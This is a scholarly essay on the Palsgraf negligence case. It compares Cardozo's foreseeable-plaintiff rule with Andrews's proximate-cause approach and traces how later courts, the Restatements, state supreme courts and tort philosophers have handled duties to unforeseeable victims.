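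Andrews can answer that Cardozo's foreseeability test is unclear too. Little quotes a federal appeals court that complained in 2002 that judges often just list reasons why an accident was unlikely and then declare it unforeseeable. The court said that no clear standard had emerged for when a harm is too improbable to count. Goodhart's own footnotes contain another reply. When one scholar objected that the foreseeability test was a string of indefinite ideas, McLaughlin answered that contract law is just as full of them, such as "reasonable time" and "reasonable impression," yet nobody concludes that there is no law of contracts. McLaughlin was defending foreseeability, but the argument works equally well for proximate cause.

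This shows that vagueness is not fatal to Andrews's rule, though it is still vaguer than Cardozo's. Cardozo asks only whether the act seemed to endanger this person. Andrews asks several questions and does not say how to weigh them, so a railroad's lawyer would find it harder to predict the result. In return, his approach lets a court be open about its reasons, even when it refuses compensation because the total would be ruinous, as in *Ryan*.

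Cowan similarly complained that a duty owed to the whole world is useless for analyzing a case. If everyone is owed care, the fact that Palsgraf was owed it doesn't help a judge decide whether she should win. Andrews would probably accept this, because he wanted courts to limit liability through proximate cause.

### Does foresight come back in?

Andrews says that a careless person is liable even for consequences that nobody could have foreseen. Yet in considering Palsgraf's own claim, he asks what someone would expect to follow from an explosion, and calls this "the factor which must determine the case before us." He seems to use foresight to decide proximate cause after rejecting it as a limit on duty.

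Andrews would reply that he uses foresight for a different purpose. Cardozo asks what the guards could have expected when they pushed the man, to decide whether they wronged Palsgraf. Andrews has already decided that they did, so he looks back at the explosion and asks how far its ordinary effects reach, to decide how much of the harm the railroad must pay for. Learned Hand, a federal judge, had taken a similar position at the advisers' meeting in October 1927. According to *What is a Tort?*, Hand said he had always supposed that people were responsible for the consequences of their acts, but only as far as they were "bound to apprehend them."

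How likely the harm to Palsgraf seems depends on the moment from which we judge it. At the push, nobody would expect her to be harmed. At the explosion, harm is likely, and by the time the scale starts to topple, it is almost certain. Andrews therefore needs a reason for starting with the explosion.

The chauffeur example supplies one. Nearly everyone agrees that the chauffeur must pay for A's death, although he could not have foreseen the dynamite, just as the guards could not have foreseen the fireworks. If he is liable to A for an unforeseeable explosion, it seems arbitrary to say he is not responsible when the same explosion cuts C. This is a strong argument against Cardozo because he was prepared to assume that A could recover.

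The argument does not work against someone who would also deny A recovery, and Goodhart apparently would. He imagines a man driving furiously down a street and setting off a hidden mine with the friction from his wheels. Goodhart considers the driver negligent towards anyone he might run down, but not in relation to the mine, because he could not have foreseen that type of consequence. On this view, the chauffeur would be liable for injuries from the crash itself but not for those from the dynamite.

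Goodhart's reason is that Cardozo limited the duty to foreseeable people but left open the assumption that someone owed a duty can recover even for unforeseeable harm. Suppose a worker carelessly drops a plank that might dent a ship but could not be expected to harm its cargo, and the plank somehow starts a fire that destroys both. If the ship and cargo have different owners, Cardozo's rule denies the cargo owner's claim. If one person owns both, the assumption would let that person recover for everything. It makes no sense for the worker's liability for the cargo to depend on who owns it. Andrews avoids the problem by allowing recovery for the cargo in both cases, subject to proximate cause, and Goodhart avoids it by denying recovery in both.

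Goodhart's limit would defeat Palsgraf's claim even if the guards owed her a duty, because a falling parcel did not threaten the kind of accident that hurt her. *What is a Tort?* says that courts in Germany, Italy and virtually every other legal system would also have refused her compensation because her injury was so improbable. A judge could therefore accept everything Andrews said about duty and still rule for the railroad.

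## Who counts as a foreseeable person?

Cardozo's rule protects people whom a careful actor would have seen to be at risk, but the actor doesn't have to know who they are. A driver who runs a red light owes care to the cyclist he hits, even if he has never heard of her, because he should expect cyclists at a crossing. The test is therefore whether he should have foreseen danger to that kind of person. Everyone belongs to many kinds at once, so the answer can depend on which one the judge picks.

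### Two descriptions of Helen Palsgraf

Whether Palsgraf was foreseeable depends on how we describe her. She was a passenger on the platform, and careless trainmen can obviously hurt passengers there. But she was also standing about thirty feet from a small parcel, if Andrews guessed the distance correctly, and hardly anyone expects a dropped parcel to hurt someone that far away.

Describing the injured person more broadly can only help her case. A careless push is at least as likely to hurt someone on the platform as it is to hurt someone standing thirty feet away on that platform. Her lawyer will therefore look for the largest group that sounds natural, and the railroad's lawyer will keep adding details. Both methods become useless at the extreme, because everyone is foreseeable as "a human being" and almost nobody is foreseeable as "a 40-year-old janitor on her way to Rockaway Beach."

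The definition of reasonable foreseeability excludes some of these descriptions. Foreseeability depends on what a careful person in the guards' position would have seen, so the description cannot mention fireworks. It should presumably include the facts that the guards could know and that affected the risk, and no others. Palsgraf's distance from the parcel meets this standard because it affected what the parcel's fall might do to her, and the guards could see roughly where people were standing. Her job does not, because it had no bearing on the risk. By this standard the second description is better, and Cardozo answered his own question correctly. He never stated such a standard, but it fits several later cases.

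### Where people stand, and how tough they are

The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, decided the Scottish appeal *Bourhill v Young* (1942) on the basis of where the claimant was when the accident happened. In October 1938 the claimant, a fish seller who was eight months pregnant, got off a tram in Edinburgh and went round to the driver's platform to collect her basket. John Young rode past the other side of the tram on a motorcycle, going too fast, and died when he hit a car that was turning across his path, 45 to 50 feet from her. She did not see the crash, but the noise gave her a nervous shock that kept her from working for some time. Her baby was stillborn five weeks later, though the trial judge was not persuaded that the shock was the cause.

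All five judges held that Young had owed the fish seller no duty, although he had plainly been careless towards the driver of the car. Lord Russell limited a driver's duty to people "so placed" that careless driving could reasonably be expected to injure them. He objected that the common statement that a driver owes care to everyone on the highway would, taken literally, include people who had already passed the vehicle and were well on their way in the opposite direction. The fish seller was behind a stationary tram that Young had already passed. Lord Thankerton thought that even flying glass was too remote a risk to count where she stood, but the dissenting judge in the Scottish court below had thought otherwise.

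The kind of carelessness also mattered. Lord Porter contrasted Young with a driver in an earlier case who had left a lorry badly braked at the top of a steep, narrow street. The lorry ran downhill with nobody steering it, so anyone in the street might have been in its path. Young was in control of his motorcycle, and in Lord Porter's view he endangered only people who turned in front of him.

The judges also had to decide how tough a rider may assume other people to be. Lord Porter thought that ordinary people in the street can put up with the noise of a collision, and that a driver is not negligent towards someone who lacks "the customary phlegm." Lord Wright agreed that the duty should generally depend on normal susceptibility, unless the actor knows of a special weakness. He added that a blind man who is run over in busy traffic cannot complain if the driver was careful and had no reason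 to notice his blindness. If the actor has wronged someone, however, he must pay for the full injury even if she was unusually frail.

In 1964 the same court heard the case of a blind man injured on a pavement. Quimbee's *Haley v. London Electricity Board*, a summary of the case, describes Haley as a telephonist who sometimes walked alone for about a hundred yards from his home, crossed the street with help and caught a bus. One October morning the Board's workers had dug a trench in the pavement and laid a long-handled tool across the way as a barrier, with the handle sloping from a few inches above the ground to about two feet. Haley's stick missed it, and the fall left him deaf. According to the headnote of the law report, ICLR's *Haley Appellant; and London Electricity Board Respondents* (1964), the barrier was good enough for people who could see.

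The House of Lords ruled for Haley. Lord Reid relied on government figures showing that about one person in 500 in the country was blind. Many did not go out alone, but a large number did, and Londoners were used to seeing them on the pavement with white sticks. A light fence like those the Post Office already used would have protected Haley.

Even a small proportion of blind people matters when many people use a pavement. If only one blind person in ten goes out alone, about one passer-by in 5,000 would be in Haley's position. If 1,000 people walked past the trench, there would be about an 18 percent chance that at least one of them was in that position. That is a high risk of a bad fall when a cheap fence would prevent it.

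Lord Wright's remark about the blind man in traffic is consistent with this. The driver in his example could have protected the man only by treating every pedestrian as possibly blind, whereas the Board could protect every blind passer-by with one fence. The burden of a precaution is supposed to matter when a court decides on breach, but it may also affect which groups the court is willing to recognize when it decides on duty.

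### People who come later

Some people are safe when a careless act takes place but enter the danger afterwards. In *Wagner v. International Ry. Co*, Cardozo (1921) considered whether a railway owes such people a duty of care. Arthur Wagner and his cousin Herbert were riding in a railway car whose doors the conductor had left open. The car lurched on a curve high on a trestle, and Herbert fell out. When the car stopped, Arthur walked 445 feet along the trestle in the dark to look for him, missed his footing and fell. The trial judge told the jurors that Arthur could win only if the conductor had invited him onto the bridge and followed him with a light, and they found for the railway.

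Judges had disagreed about whether a rescuer should have a claim. Wagner's case relied on *Eckert v. Long Island Railroad* (1871), about a man who died saving a child from a train. According to the Historical Society of the New York Courts, the dissenters in *Eckert* thought the man had acted voluntarily, with full knowledge of the danger, and so at his own risk.

Cardozo ordered a new trial for Wagner, in an opinion that Andrews joined. "Danger invites rescue," he wrote, and a wrong to the person in peril is "a wrong also to his rescuer." This held even though Arthur had had time to think. The new jury would still have to decide whether the railway's carelessness had caused Herbert's fall, and whether Arthur's search was reasonable or foolhardy.

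The rescue rule in *Wagner* is consistent with Cardozo's opinion in *Palsgraf* seven years later. If the man with the package had fallen beside the moving train and Mrs. Palsgraf had jumped down to pull him clear, she might well have had a claim, because a careful guard would have seen the danger to him and could have expected somebody to help. But Cardozo also wrote in *Wagner* that the wrongdoer may not have foreseen a rescuer and "is accountable as if he had." He may have meant only that a railway can be liable without having thought of a rescuer, as long as a careful railway would have. Or he may have meant that the law counts rescuers as foreseeable even when nobody would have expected one. It is also unclear which part of a negligence claim he was discussing. A review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, reports that the historians Kenneth Abraham and G. Edward White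 read *Wagner* as a case about proximate cause, though the opinion doesn't explicitly mention proximate cause.

The claimant may not exist at the time of the careless act. In 1965 a hospital in Illinois twice gave a 13-year-old girl, Emma Renslow, incompatible blood. Her body produced antibodies that could attack the blood of a child she might later carry. She learned of this eight years later, during a pregnancy, and her daughter was born with damage to the brain and nervous system. The Illinois Supreme Court let the daughter sue in *Renslow v. Mennonite Hospital* (1977). Courts already allowed claims for injuries very early in pregnancy, when the person at fault might not have known there was a child, and the judges thought it illogical to refuse a child conceived later. The patient's future children were a definite enough group to be owed a duty, and some philosophers likewise hold that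 people can owe duties to others under a general description of this kind.

By contrast, New York's highest court rejected a similar claim in *Albala v. City of New York* (1981). Doctors had perforated a woman's uterus during an abortion in 1971, and she said that this had caused brain damage in a son she conceived about four years later. Her future children were a similar group to Emma Renslow's, and the court rejected the claim on grounds other than the boy being unforeseeable. It said that foreseeability alone does not create a duty, and it feared that if it allowed such claims, it could find no sensible place to limit liability. It also worried that doctors would protect themselves against lawsuits by future children at the expense of their current patients. Judges sometimes refuse to recognize a duty to foreseeable people for reasons like these, especially when the duty would cover a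 great many people.

### The passenger in the stolen car

One night in July 2006, in the village of Paisley, Ontario, a 15-year-old known as J and his 16-year-old friend C drank alcohol and smoked cannabis. They then took an unlocked car, with the keys inside, from Rankin's Garage. C crashed it, seriously injuring J, who sued the garage.

Ontario's appeal court held that the garage owed him a duty. Mondaq's *Extra extra garage owes duty of care to intoxicated minors who steal* quotes its reasoning that minors are "relatively immature" and lack an adult's judgment, especially after alcohol and drugs. The Supreme Court of Canada reversed that decision 7–2 in *Rankin (Rankin's Garage & Sales) v. J.J.* (2018). According to the court's summary, *Case in Brief* (2018), a business is responsible only if it should have known both that someone could steal the car and that someone could be hurt by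 the thief's unsafe driving.

The law firm Norton Rose Fulbright explains in *Unlocked cars leave door open to unwanted duty of care* that the evidence concerned the risk of theft, but not the risk of theft by minors or of such a theft ending in a crash. Justice Andromache Karakatsanis, writing for the majority, refused to assume that anyone who leaves keys in an unlocked car should expect an injury.

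The garage had to foresee a theft and then a crash. Describing the thief more specifically, as a drunk teenager, makes a crash after the theft much more likely but the theft itself less likely. The Ontario court concentrated on how badly teenagers drive, while the Supreme Court wanted evidence that teenagers were likely to be the thieves. Asking what the garage knew doesn't settle the matter, because it had no particular thief in mind. The Supreme Court majority was arguably a little strict, since teenage joyriding is a fairly well-known danger. It disagreed with the Ontario court mainly about how much proof each step needs, which the foreseeability test does not specify.

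### Is the choice of description arbitrary?

Owen's *Figuring Foreseeability* quotes an old complaint about the test: "in one sense everything is foreseeable, in another sense nothing." Witt and Savige's *Foreseeability Conventions* (2023) traces the complaint through several generations of critics. In 1952 the law professor Clarence Morris sorted accidents into three types: those so typical that no jury would call them unforeseeable, those so freakish that no jury would call them foreseeable, and the vast majority, which he thought lie in between. A court will find an accident in this middle group unforeseeable if it describes the accident in detail and foreseeable if it describes it generally, but there is no legal rule for how much detail to use.

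Michael Moore, a lawyer and philosopher, distinguishes this problem with foreseeability from ordinary vagueness. A vague word such as "tall" is unclear only in borderline cases, but whether an event was foreseeable can have clear and opposite answers, depending on which of its many true descriptions we use.

Witt and Savige illustrate the point with two descriptions of Palsgraf's accident, one detailed and one general. They say that Cardozo chose the detailed description and Andrews the general one. This isn't quite right about Andrews, who thought the guards owed Palsgraf care however she was described. When he did consider foresight, he asked what was foreseeable given the explosion.

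The critics are right that the word "foreseeable" doesn't settle how to describe the plaintiff, but they overstate how much freedom this leaves judges, at least where the actor could see the facts that mattered. A judge who calls Palsgraf "a passenger on the platform" has to ignore her distance from the parcel, and one who calls the fish seller in *Bourhill v Young* "a person on the highway" has to ignore that Young had already passed her. The criticism is much stronger when the harm depends on what an unknown third person will do, as in *Rankin*.

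Owen accepts that the foreseeability test is elusive but thinks negligence law cannot do without it. In his view, an act that causes harm is not meaningfully wrong if the actor could not possibly have contemplated that it might. That is a good reason to keep foreseeability somewhere in the law, but it doesn't tell a judge which group to use.

### Do shared conventions settle it?

Witt and Savige concede that foreseeability has no definite meaning in the abstract. They argue that it works anyway because lawyers, judges and juries have developed shared conventions for applying it to recurring situations.

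Courts follow some conventions about how specifically to describe a loss when deciding whether it was foreseeable. In contract cases, they ask whether the parties could have foreseen the particular loss. In negligence cases, it is often enough that a loss of the same general type was foreseeable. The word "foreseeable" therefore leads to different results in the two kinds of case, and lawyers can predict them.

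Other conventions settle foreseeability for a whole class of cases in advance. For example, if doctors carelessly make an accident victim's injuries worse, courts generally treat this as foreseeable to whoever caused the accident, without examining whether it was. They have treated rescuers as foreseeable in the same way since *Wagner*.

Witt and Savige's main illustration is a flood on the Buffalo River. In January 1959 a badly moored cargo ship broke loose and knocked a second ship free, and both drifted downstream and hit a drawbridge, whose operator had left early for a tavern. The ships jammed there, and the water and ice that backed up behind them flooded industrial sites for miles. Judge Henry Friendly, ruling in 1964, asked whether people with property along the river below the mooring were foreseeable victims of a loose ship, and they plainly were. He did not require the property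 owners to show that anyone could have foreseen a flood coming about in that way.

Moore had already objected to this kind of solution, arguing that there are too many true descriptions for habit to choose between, and that habits conflict. For example, the Buffalo flood fits two familiar headings, as ordinary property damage and as a very strange ship collision. Witt and Savige reply that judges never face all the possible descriptions. A judge usually chooses between two, one proposed by each side, and the choice has to fit purposes the law already has, such as discouraging careless behavior and spreading losses. The decision then guides later courts.

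This account convincingly explains why lawyers can often predict the outcome of familiar cases, but it is less convincing about the first case of a new kind. Narrowing the choice to two descriptions doesn't help much if they lead to opposite outcomes, which is why each side proposed its own. The judges in Palsgraf had two descriptions available and split 4–3. The law's general purposes may not settle the choice either, since making the railroad pay would spread the loss, while refusing to do so would spare it from having to guard against every parcel.

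Witt and Savige say that Cardozo's opinion supplied its own convention of asking about the risk to the particular claimant rather than to a class such as passengers. They describe that claimant as a person many feet down the platform, but that description also defines a class. Under the convention, judges look at where the claimant stood, which is useful, but they have no rule for what else to include in the description. Elsewhere in the article, Witt and Savige make the same objection to other courts, which ask about a class of persons without saying how broad the class should be.

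Some of the conventions also have little to do with foresight. Witt and Savige quote the legal philosopher Arthur Ripstein's observation that the law always treats people who rescue lives as foreseeable, however unlikely they are, but does not do the same for people who rescue property, however common they are. In many states, a firefighter cannot sue the person whose carelessness started the fire. Witt and Savige count this as a convention about foreseeability, citing a Connecticut court's reasoning that firefighters arrive at unforeseeable times and may enter unusual parts of a building. But firefighters are among the most foreseeable people at a fire. Witt and Savige also mention better explanations, such as that firefighters already receive pay and benefits for taking the risk, and that nobody should be afraid to call for help.

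Cardozo claimed that the risk a careful person would perceive determines who is owed care. If judges decide who is foreseeable partly by asking who should be able to sue, Witt and Savige keep the word "foreseeable" in their defense but give up much of his claim. The law would then be closer to the view of Andrews, who said openly that judges draw the line for practical reasons.

Conventions can also fail when people no longer share them, as Witt and Savige admit. They discuss a Louisiana police officer who was hit by a rock-like object at a Black Lives Matter protest and sued one of its leaders, DeRay Mckesson. A federal appeals panel described the risk broadly, as injury from a badly run protest, and found it foreseeable. A dissenting judge described it as an attack on an officer by someone other than Mckesson, and did not find it foreseeable. Witt and Savige thought that the firefighter's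 rule, which also covers police officers, would have ended the case without anyone having to choose between these descriptions. In 2022 the Louisiana Supreme Court held that the state had already abolished the rule, and adopted the broad description.

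## Which opinion do courts follow today?

Most American courts now side with Cardozo, at least in what they say about duty. In a 2021 article quoted in *What is a Tort?*, the law professor Mark Geistfeld wrote that courts in "the vast majority of states now follow Palsgraf," meaning that they require the breach of a relational duty, one owed to the person suing or to a group she belongs to.

In 1953 Prosser found later decisions in "disagreement and confusion," even when they cited Palsgraf. Posner wrote in 1990 that only a minority of states had adopted the rule that defendants owe no duty to unforeseeable plaintiffs, and that most still applied proximate cause in a confused way, as Andrews had.

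The gap between Posner and Geistfeld may partly reflect real change over three decades, but some of it probably comes from what each man counted. As Cardi explains in *Purging Foreseeability* (2005), courts use foreseeability to decide duty, breach and proximate cause. A state could be counted as following either Cardozo or Andrews if its judges look for a foreseeable plaintiff when they rule on duty and its juries decide proximate cause using a list of questions like Andrews's. Unforeseeable plaintiffs are also rare, so a court can repeat Cardozo's rule for years in cases where it makes no difference.

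### What the three Restatements did

The first Restatement (1934) adopted Cardozo's rule, and the second (1965) changed it only slightly. Malchow explains in *Wisconsin's Law of Negligence is Inherently Incompatible with the Restatement* that a claimant must pass two foreseeability tests under the second Restatement. The defendant owed her a duty only if a careful person could have foreseen harm to her or to a group she belongs to. The conduct was a proximate cause only if her harm was of a kind that made the conduct risky.

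The second test addresses a question Cardozo left open when he assumed that a foreseeable person might recover for any consequence, however strange. The standard illustration is *The Wagon Mound*, the 1961 Privy Council ruling that rejected *Polemis*. Oil from the ship of that name leaked into the water around a dock where men were welding, and it caught fire. The dock's owner was a foreseeable victim because oil fouls docks, but he could not recover for the fire damage because nobody could have foreseen a fire.

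The American Law Institute adopted the relevant part of the third Restatement in 2010. Under section 7(a), anyone whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm ordinarily has a duty to take reasonable care. Section 7(b) lets a court deny or limit liability for a class of cases, but only if the court states a reason of principle or policy. Neither provision requires the judge to ask whether the particular claimant was foreseeable.

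Foreseeability comes in later, in deciding breach and scope of liability. For breach, it concerns what might have happened to anyone. Cardi imagines two friends who get equally drunk and pass out while driving home in separate cars. One knocks over a mailbox and the other kills two teenagers in a parked car. They are equally negligent because the foreseeable dangers of their driving were the same. Scope of liability is the third Restatement's replacement for proximate cause. Under section 29, it covers only harm of the same general type as the harms that made the conduct careless.

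Helen Palsgraf would get further under these rules, but she would probably still lose. The push put the man boarding the train at risk of falling, so the railroad had a duty of care, and a jury could find that the guards breached it. Section 29 would be the obstacle, because an explosion is a different type of harm from a fall or a broken parcel. Her lawyer could answer that the general type was "injury to a passenger on the platform," and the court would again face the old problem of how broadly to describe a risk.

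That reason for rejecting her claim is closer to Goodhart's than to Cardozo's or Andrews's. Owen complained that the third Restatement discards both Cardozo's work on duty and Andrews's insight that juries should weigh many considerations of fairness. He has a point, since section 29 applies only one test.

Cardozo's rule and the third Restatement come apart more clearly when the injury is ordinary but the victim is not. Imagine a man driving much too fast on his own fenced land, with a friend in the passenger seat. He hits a camper whom he had no reason to expect there. Under Cardozo's rule the driver was careless towards the friend and not towards the camper, so the camper loses. Under section 7 the driver owed a duty of care because he was creating a risk of physical harm. The camper could then argue that being hurt by a speeding car is just the type of harm that made the driving careless.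 (Special rules about trespassers might still defeat the claim.)

### The states that changed and the states that refused

Steenson's *Close Encounters of the Third Kind* (2023) sorts state courts by how they have responded to the third Restatement. The table lists the main groups, with one ruling for each.

| What the courts do | States | A ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Take foreseeability out of duty, in the states where Steenson says the third Restatement "finds a home" | Arizona, Iowa, Nebraska, New Mexico | *Thompson v. Kaczinski* (Iowa, 2009) |
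| Take foreseeability out of duty and note that the third Restatement agrees | California, Utah, Wisconsin | *Mower v. Baird* (Utah, 2018) |
| Leave foreseeability to the jury except in extreme cases | Oregon | *Piazza v. Kellim* (2016) |
| Keep foreseeability in duty but send close cases to the jury | Minnesota | *Senogles v. Carlson* (2017) |
| Expressly refuse the change | Delaware, Indiana, Kansas | *Goodwin v. Yeakle's Sports Bar & Grill* (Indiana, 2016) |

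In total, seven states have removed foreseeability from the test for duty, and three have expressly refused to. Many others have not changed their approach, some without mentioning the third Restatement. Indiana's supreme court called the critics of foreseeability "able and skillful" but kept what it described as the majority rule.

Some states do not fit neatly into one group. Arizona's supreme court keeps foreseeability out of duty, but in *Quiroz v. ALCOA* (2018) it declined to adopt the presumption that creating a risk creates a duty. California judges still consider whether a whole category of harm is foreseeable when they decide whether to make an exception to the general duty.

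Iowa departed most clearly from the foreseeability test for duty. In *Thompson*, the wind had blown a dismantled trampoline from a yard onto a road, and a driver crashed while swerving to avoid it. *The Impact of Delegating Foreseeability Analysis to the Finder of Fact* (Sloven, 2015) describes how the Iowa Supreme Court endorsed a general duty of reasonable care and told the state's judges to stop considering foreseeability when they rule on duty. The court also replaced the term "proximate cause" with "scope of liability."

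Kansas courts, by contrast, require both a foreseeable plaintiff and a foreseeable probability of harm before they will find a duty. In *Manley v. Hallbauer* (2018), a case about a crash at an intersection of two gravel roads without signs or signals, the Kansas Supreme Court followed its older decisions and found no duty.

Delaware explained its refusal most fully. In *Riedel v. ICI Americas* (2009), a woman sued her husband's employer because he had carried asbestos home on his clothes. The Delaware Supreme Court asked both sides for extra arguments about the third Restatement, then decided that adopting it was "simply too wide a leap." The judges feared, for example, that section 7 would create a duty for bars over what drunk customers do, an area of liability they had always left to the legislature.

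Steenson calls this example a straw man, because courts that adopt section 7 can still limit duties. Steenson is right about the outcome, since Delaware could have kept protecting bars under section 7(b). But its judges would have had to supply their own policy reason, and they thought making such policy was not their role. Delaware overruled *Riedel* on the asbestos question in 2018, and now lets a person who regularly washes a spouse's contaminated work clothes sue the employer for failing to warn.

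### Wisconsin

Wisconsin follows Andrews's dissent more closely than any other state. Malchow counts it as one of only two that have expressly adopted the dissent. Its courts have said for about a century that everyone owes a duty to the world at large, and they ask only whether a careful person would have foreseen harm to somebody. If so, the jury decides whether the defendant breached the duty and whether the breach was a "substantial factor" in the injury, a phrase Andrews also used.

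According to Malchow, *The Wagon Mound* would probably be decided the other way there. The leak could foreseeably damage something, and it was a substantial factor in the fire, so the dock's owner would have a complete negligence claim.

The judge can still refuse the claim on grounds of public policy. The usual list has six:

- The injury is too remote from the careless act.
- The damages are out of all proportion to the fault.
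- The harm is highly extraordinary given what the defendant did.
- Liability would put an unreasonable burden on the defendant.
- Liability would invite fraudulent claims.
- There would be no sensible place to stop.

The Wisconsin Supreme Court used this power in *Stephenson v. Universal Metrics*. A man indicated to a bartender that he would drive a drunk colleague home, so the bartender kept serving the colleague. The man then declined to drive, and the colleague drove and killed another motorist. The court held that a jury could find the man negligent, but it barred the claim on three of the six grounds.

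Andrews said that courts cut off liability for practical reasons, and Wisconsin's judges do so openly. But Andrews deferred to the jury, whereas a Wisconsin judge can accept everything the jury found and still deny the claimant damages. In Wisconsin, the railroad would have owed Palsgraf a duty, but a judge could then have decided that a fireworks explosion was too extraordinary a result of a push. Malchow calls the system "simple, elegant, and honest." It is honest, but results are hard to predict because lawyers have to guess what a particular judge will find too extraordinary.

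### What turns on the choice

Many claims fail whichever rule a court uses. In an old Georgia case that Malchow describes, a railroad carelessly put a passenger off at the wrong station. She had to spend the night in a hotel, where a lamp exploded and injured her. The court blamed the hotel and found no proximate cause. Malchow expects a Wisconsin judge would have called the injury too remote.

The choice matters more for whether a judge or a jury decides. Judges rule on duty themselves, but they can end a case over breach or proximate cause only if no reasonable jury could find for the claimant. Cardi argues that judges who use foreseeability to rule on duty are deciding questions that belong to the jury, without applying that test. He also thinks the word "foreseeability" can hide a judge's real reasons.

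In *UDR Texas Properties v. Petrie* (2017), a man who had been robbed and assaulted while visiting an apartment complex sued its owner, arguing that the owner should have known about the local crime rate and made the place safer. The trial judge heard rival experts for two days and ruled that the owner owed him no duty. An appeals court reversed, but the Texas Supreme Court reversed the appeals court because the visitor had offered no evidence of how burdensome it would have been to prevent the crime. Justice Don Willett agreed with the result but was troubled that the hearing on duty had taken up questions that Texas normally leaves to juries.

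Other judges worry more about giving juries too much power. Steenson reports that a Kentucky appeals judge warned of catastrophe if the state fully adopted the third Restatement's approach and let jurors take over the court's role. But a Tennessee appeals court pleaded with the state's supreme court to adopt that approach, because trial judges were in an impossible position.

Hylton reads *Palsgraf* as a transfer of power from juries to judges. He was replying to Benjamin Zipursky, a law professor who treats the case as a foundation for a theory of tort law. Hylton objects that many of Cardozo's opinions are hard to reconcile with one another, so they make a poor foundation.

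The rule did transfer power from juries to judges, but it is less certain that Cardozo intended this, since *Perry*, the blasting-caps case, shows that he could already keep a claim from a jury by ruling on proximate cause. Hylton's reading is therefore a better explanation of why later judges found the rule useful than of why Cardozo wrote it.

Cardi, writing while section 7 was still a draft, expected results to shift "only at the margins" if every state adopted it. Judges would still dismiss weak claims, but they would have to either say that no reasonable jury could accept them or give their policy reasons openly.

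In *An Empirical Assessment of the Foreseeability Test*, Edwards (2024) tested whether accidental deaths, infant mortality and the number of new tort cases are affected by treating foreseeability as part of duty or of proximate cause, and by having judges or juries decide it. Edwards could separate the two effects because many states let juries decide foreseeability even when it is part of duty. Edwards found little evidence that the choice between duty and proximate cause matters, but accidental deaths and infant mortality rose in states where judges decide foreseeability.

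One possible explanation is that judges throw out more claims, which gives businesses and hospitals less reason to be careful. But the finding needs caution because states do not choose their negligence rules at random, and many other things affect whether infants survive. It is better evidence that lawyers have argued too much about the label than that judges' rulings on foreseeability cause deaths.

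### England, Germany and Italy

In English law, as in Cardozo's opinion, a duty of care depends on whether harm to the claimant was foreseeable. *What is a Tort?* treats *Bourhill v Young*, in which a fish seller lost because of where she was standing, as the British counterpart of *Palsgraf*. Since *The Wagon Mound*, English courts have also required the kind of damage to be foreseeable, so claimants face much the same two tests as under the second Restatement.

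The German and Italian civil codes have general rules about causing injury, and neither text separately requires the claimant to be someone the defendant could have foreseen hurting. Under section 823(1) of the German code, a person who intentionally or negligently, and unlawfully, injures someone's life, body, health, freedom or property must pay for the resulting damage. Article 2043 of the Italian code covers any intentional or negligent act that causes "unjust damage," which Italian lawyers usually take to mean damage to a right or a protected interest.

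Palsgraf would still have lost in Germany or Italy, although the wording of the law there might seem to favor her more than English law does, because it certainly protects bodily safety. German and Italian courts can reject so improbable a claim without first deciding that the guards owed a duty only to other people. Their agreement is therefore good support for Cardozo's result but very little support for his theory of duty.

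## Can you wrong someone you could not have foreseen?

Cardozo's theory of duty depends on the claim that the guards did not wrong Helen Palsgraf, because they had no reason to think she was in danger. Whether he was right depends on what it takes to wrong someone, which philosophers and law professors still debate, mostly using hypothetical cases.

The philosopher Judith Thomson imagined a woman who flips a light switch at home and, through an unforeseeable freak current, electrocutes her neighbor. In one sense the woman has done nothing wrong, because she had no reason to expect harm and nobody could live by a duty to leave light switches alone. But Thomson held that the woman infringed her neighbor's right not to be injured.

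Both judgments can be true. The woman's duty to be careful is evidence-relative, meaning that it depends on what she had reason to believe, but the neighbor's right is fact-relative, so whether she infringed it depends on what she actually did to him. The law sometimes enforces fact-relative rights directly. For example, someone who walks across another person's land can be a trespasser even if he had every reason to think the land was his.

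For most injuries, though, both the law and ordinary morality also require some fault. Thomson thought guilt would be out of place for someone who was not at fault. Lewinsohn (2024), in *‘I didn’t know it was you’*, points out that Thomson did not say such a person had to pay compensation.

Palsgraf's accident falls somewhere between the light switch case and an ordinary car crash, because the judges assumed that the guards had been careless, but not in a way that seemed to endanger her.

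### The case for Cardozo

People can act wrongly without wronging anyone. Blowing up a beautiful cave that nobody will ever see is probably wrong, but it has no victim. Cardozo's modern defenders think that tort law, which covers negligence and other private injuries such as battery and defamation, is only about wrongs that have a victim. They think its purpose is to redress one person's mistreatment of another.

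Ketan Ramakrishnan's *What is a Tort?* sorts these defenders into two groups. The law professors John Goldberg and Benjamin Zipursky regard each tort as a legal version of a familiar way of mistreating people, and leave the details to the courts. Ernest Weinrib and Arthur Ripstein, who draw on Kant, think all torts share one underlying wrong, which is acting as another person's master. People do this when they use someone's body or property without consent, or expose either to an abnormal risk.

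*Civil Recourse and Separation of Wrongs and Remedies* (Ripstein 2011) states an idea that the camps largely share, though they disagree about much else, including what tort law's remedies are for. A court should ask only what one person wrongfully did to the other. It is not enough that one person acted wrongly and something bad happened to somebody else, which is how Cardozo saw Palsgraf's claim.

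Ripstein also argues that a duty must be able to guide conduct. A guard deciding how to help a man onto a train cannot take account of a woman he has no reason to think about, so he cannot owe her a duty. Zipursky relies more on what carelessness expresses. He treats a tort as an affront to the victim's personality, a phrase he borrows from Cardozo, and it is hard to affront someone you have no reason to think about.

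The argument from guidance is weaker than it looks, since the guards already had reason enough not to knock the package loose. Slavny (2025), in *Relational Fault and Unforeseeable Victims*, gives a clearer example, in which pressing a button will kill one random person somewhere in the world. A man who owes it to everyone alive not to press the button can fulfill that duty by leaving it alone, without thinking about everyone alive. A duty has to guide action, but people can follow it without knowing everyone to whom they owe it. This reply does not defeat Zipursky's argument, which is about how the actor regarded the victim and not about what he had to do.

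### The hidden owner

Ramakrishnan agrees that people cannot mistreat someone they have no reason to think about, but he denies that a victim must show mistreatment to recover damages.

He imagines a builder working near a building that seems to belong only to Alma, a celebrity famous for not suing people. To limit his legal risk, the builder investigates the ownership so thoroughly that a second owner becomes extremely improbable. The builder then works carelessly and destroys the building, which turns out to have been partly owned by a woman named Bessie. Surely he must compensate Bessie as well as Alma. Yet he had no reason to believe Bessie existed, so it is hard to see how he could have been careless towards her.

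Cardozo's defenders can answer that the builder should have known he might harm the building's owners, whoever they were, and that Bessie was one of them. Weinrib wrote that it does not matter whether the railroad foresaw danger to Palsgraf "as a specific and identified person." John Oberdiek, another legal philosopher, likewise says that people can owe a duty of care to someone they can describe only in general terms.

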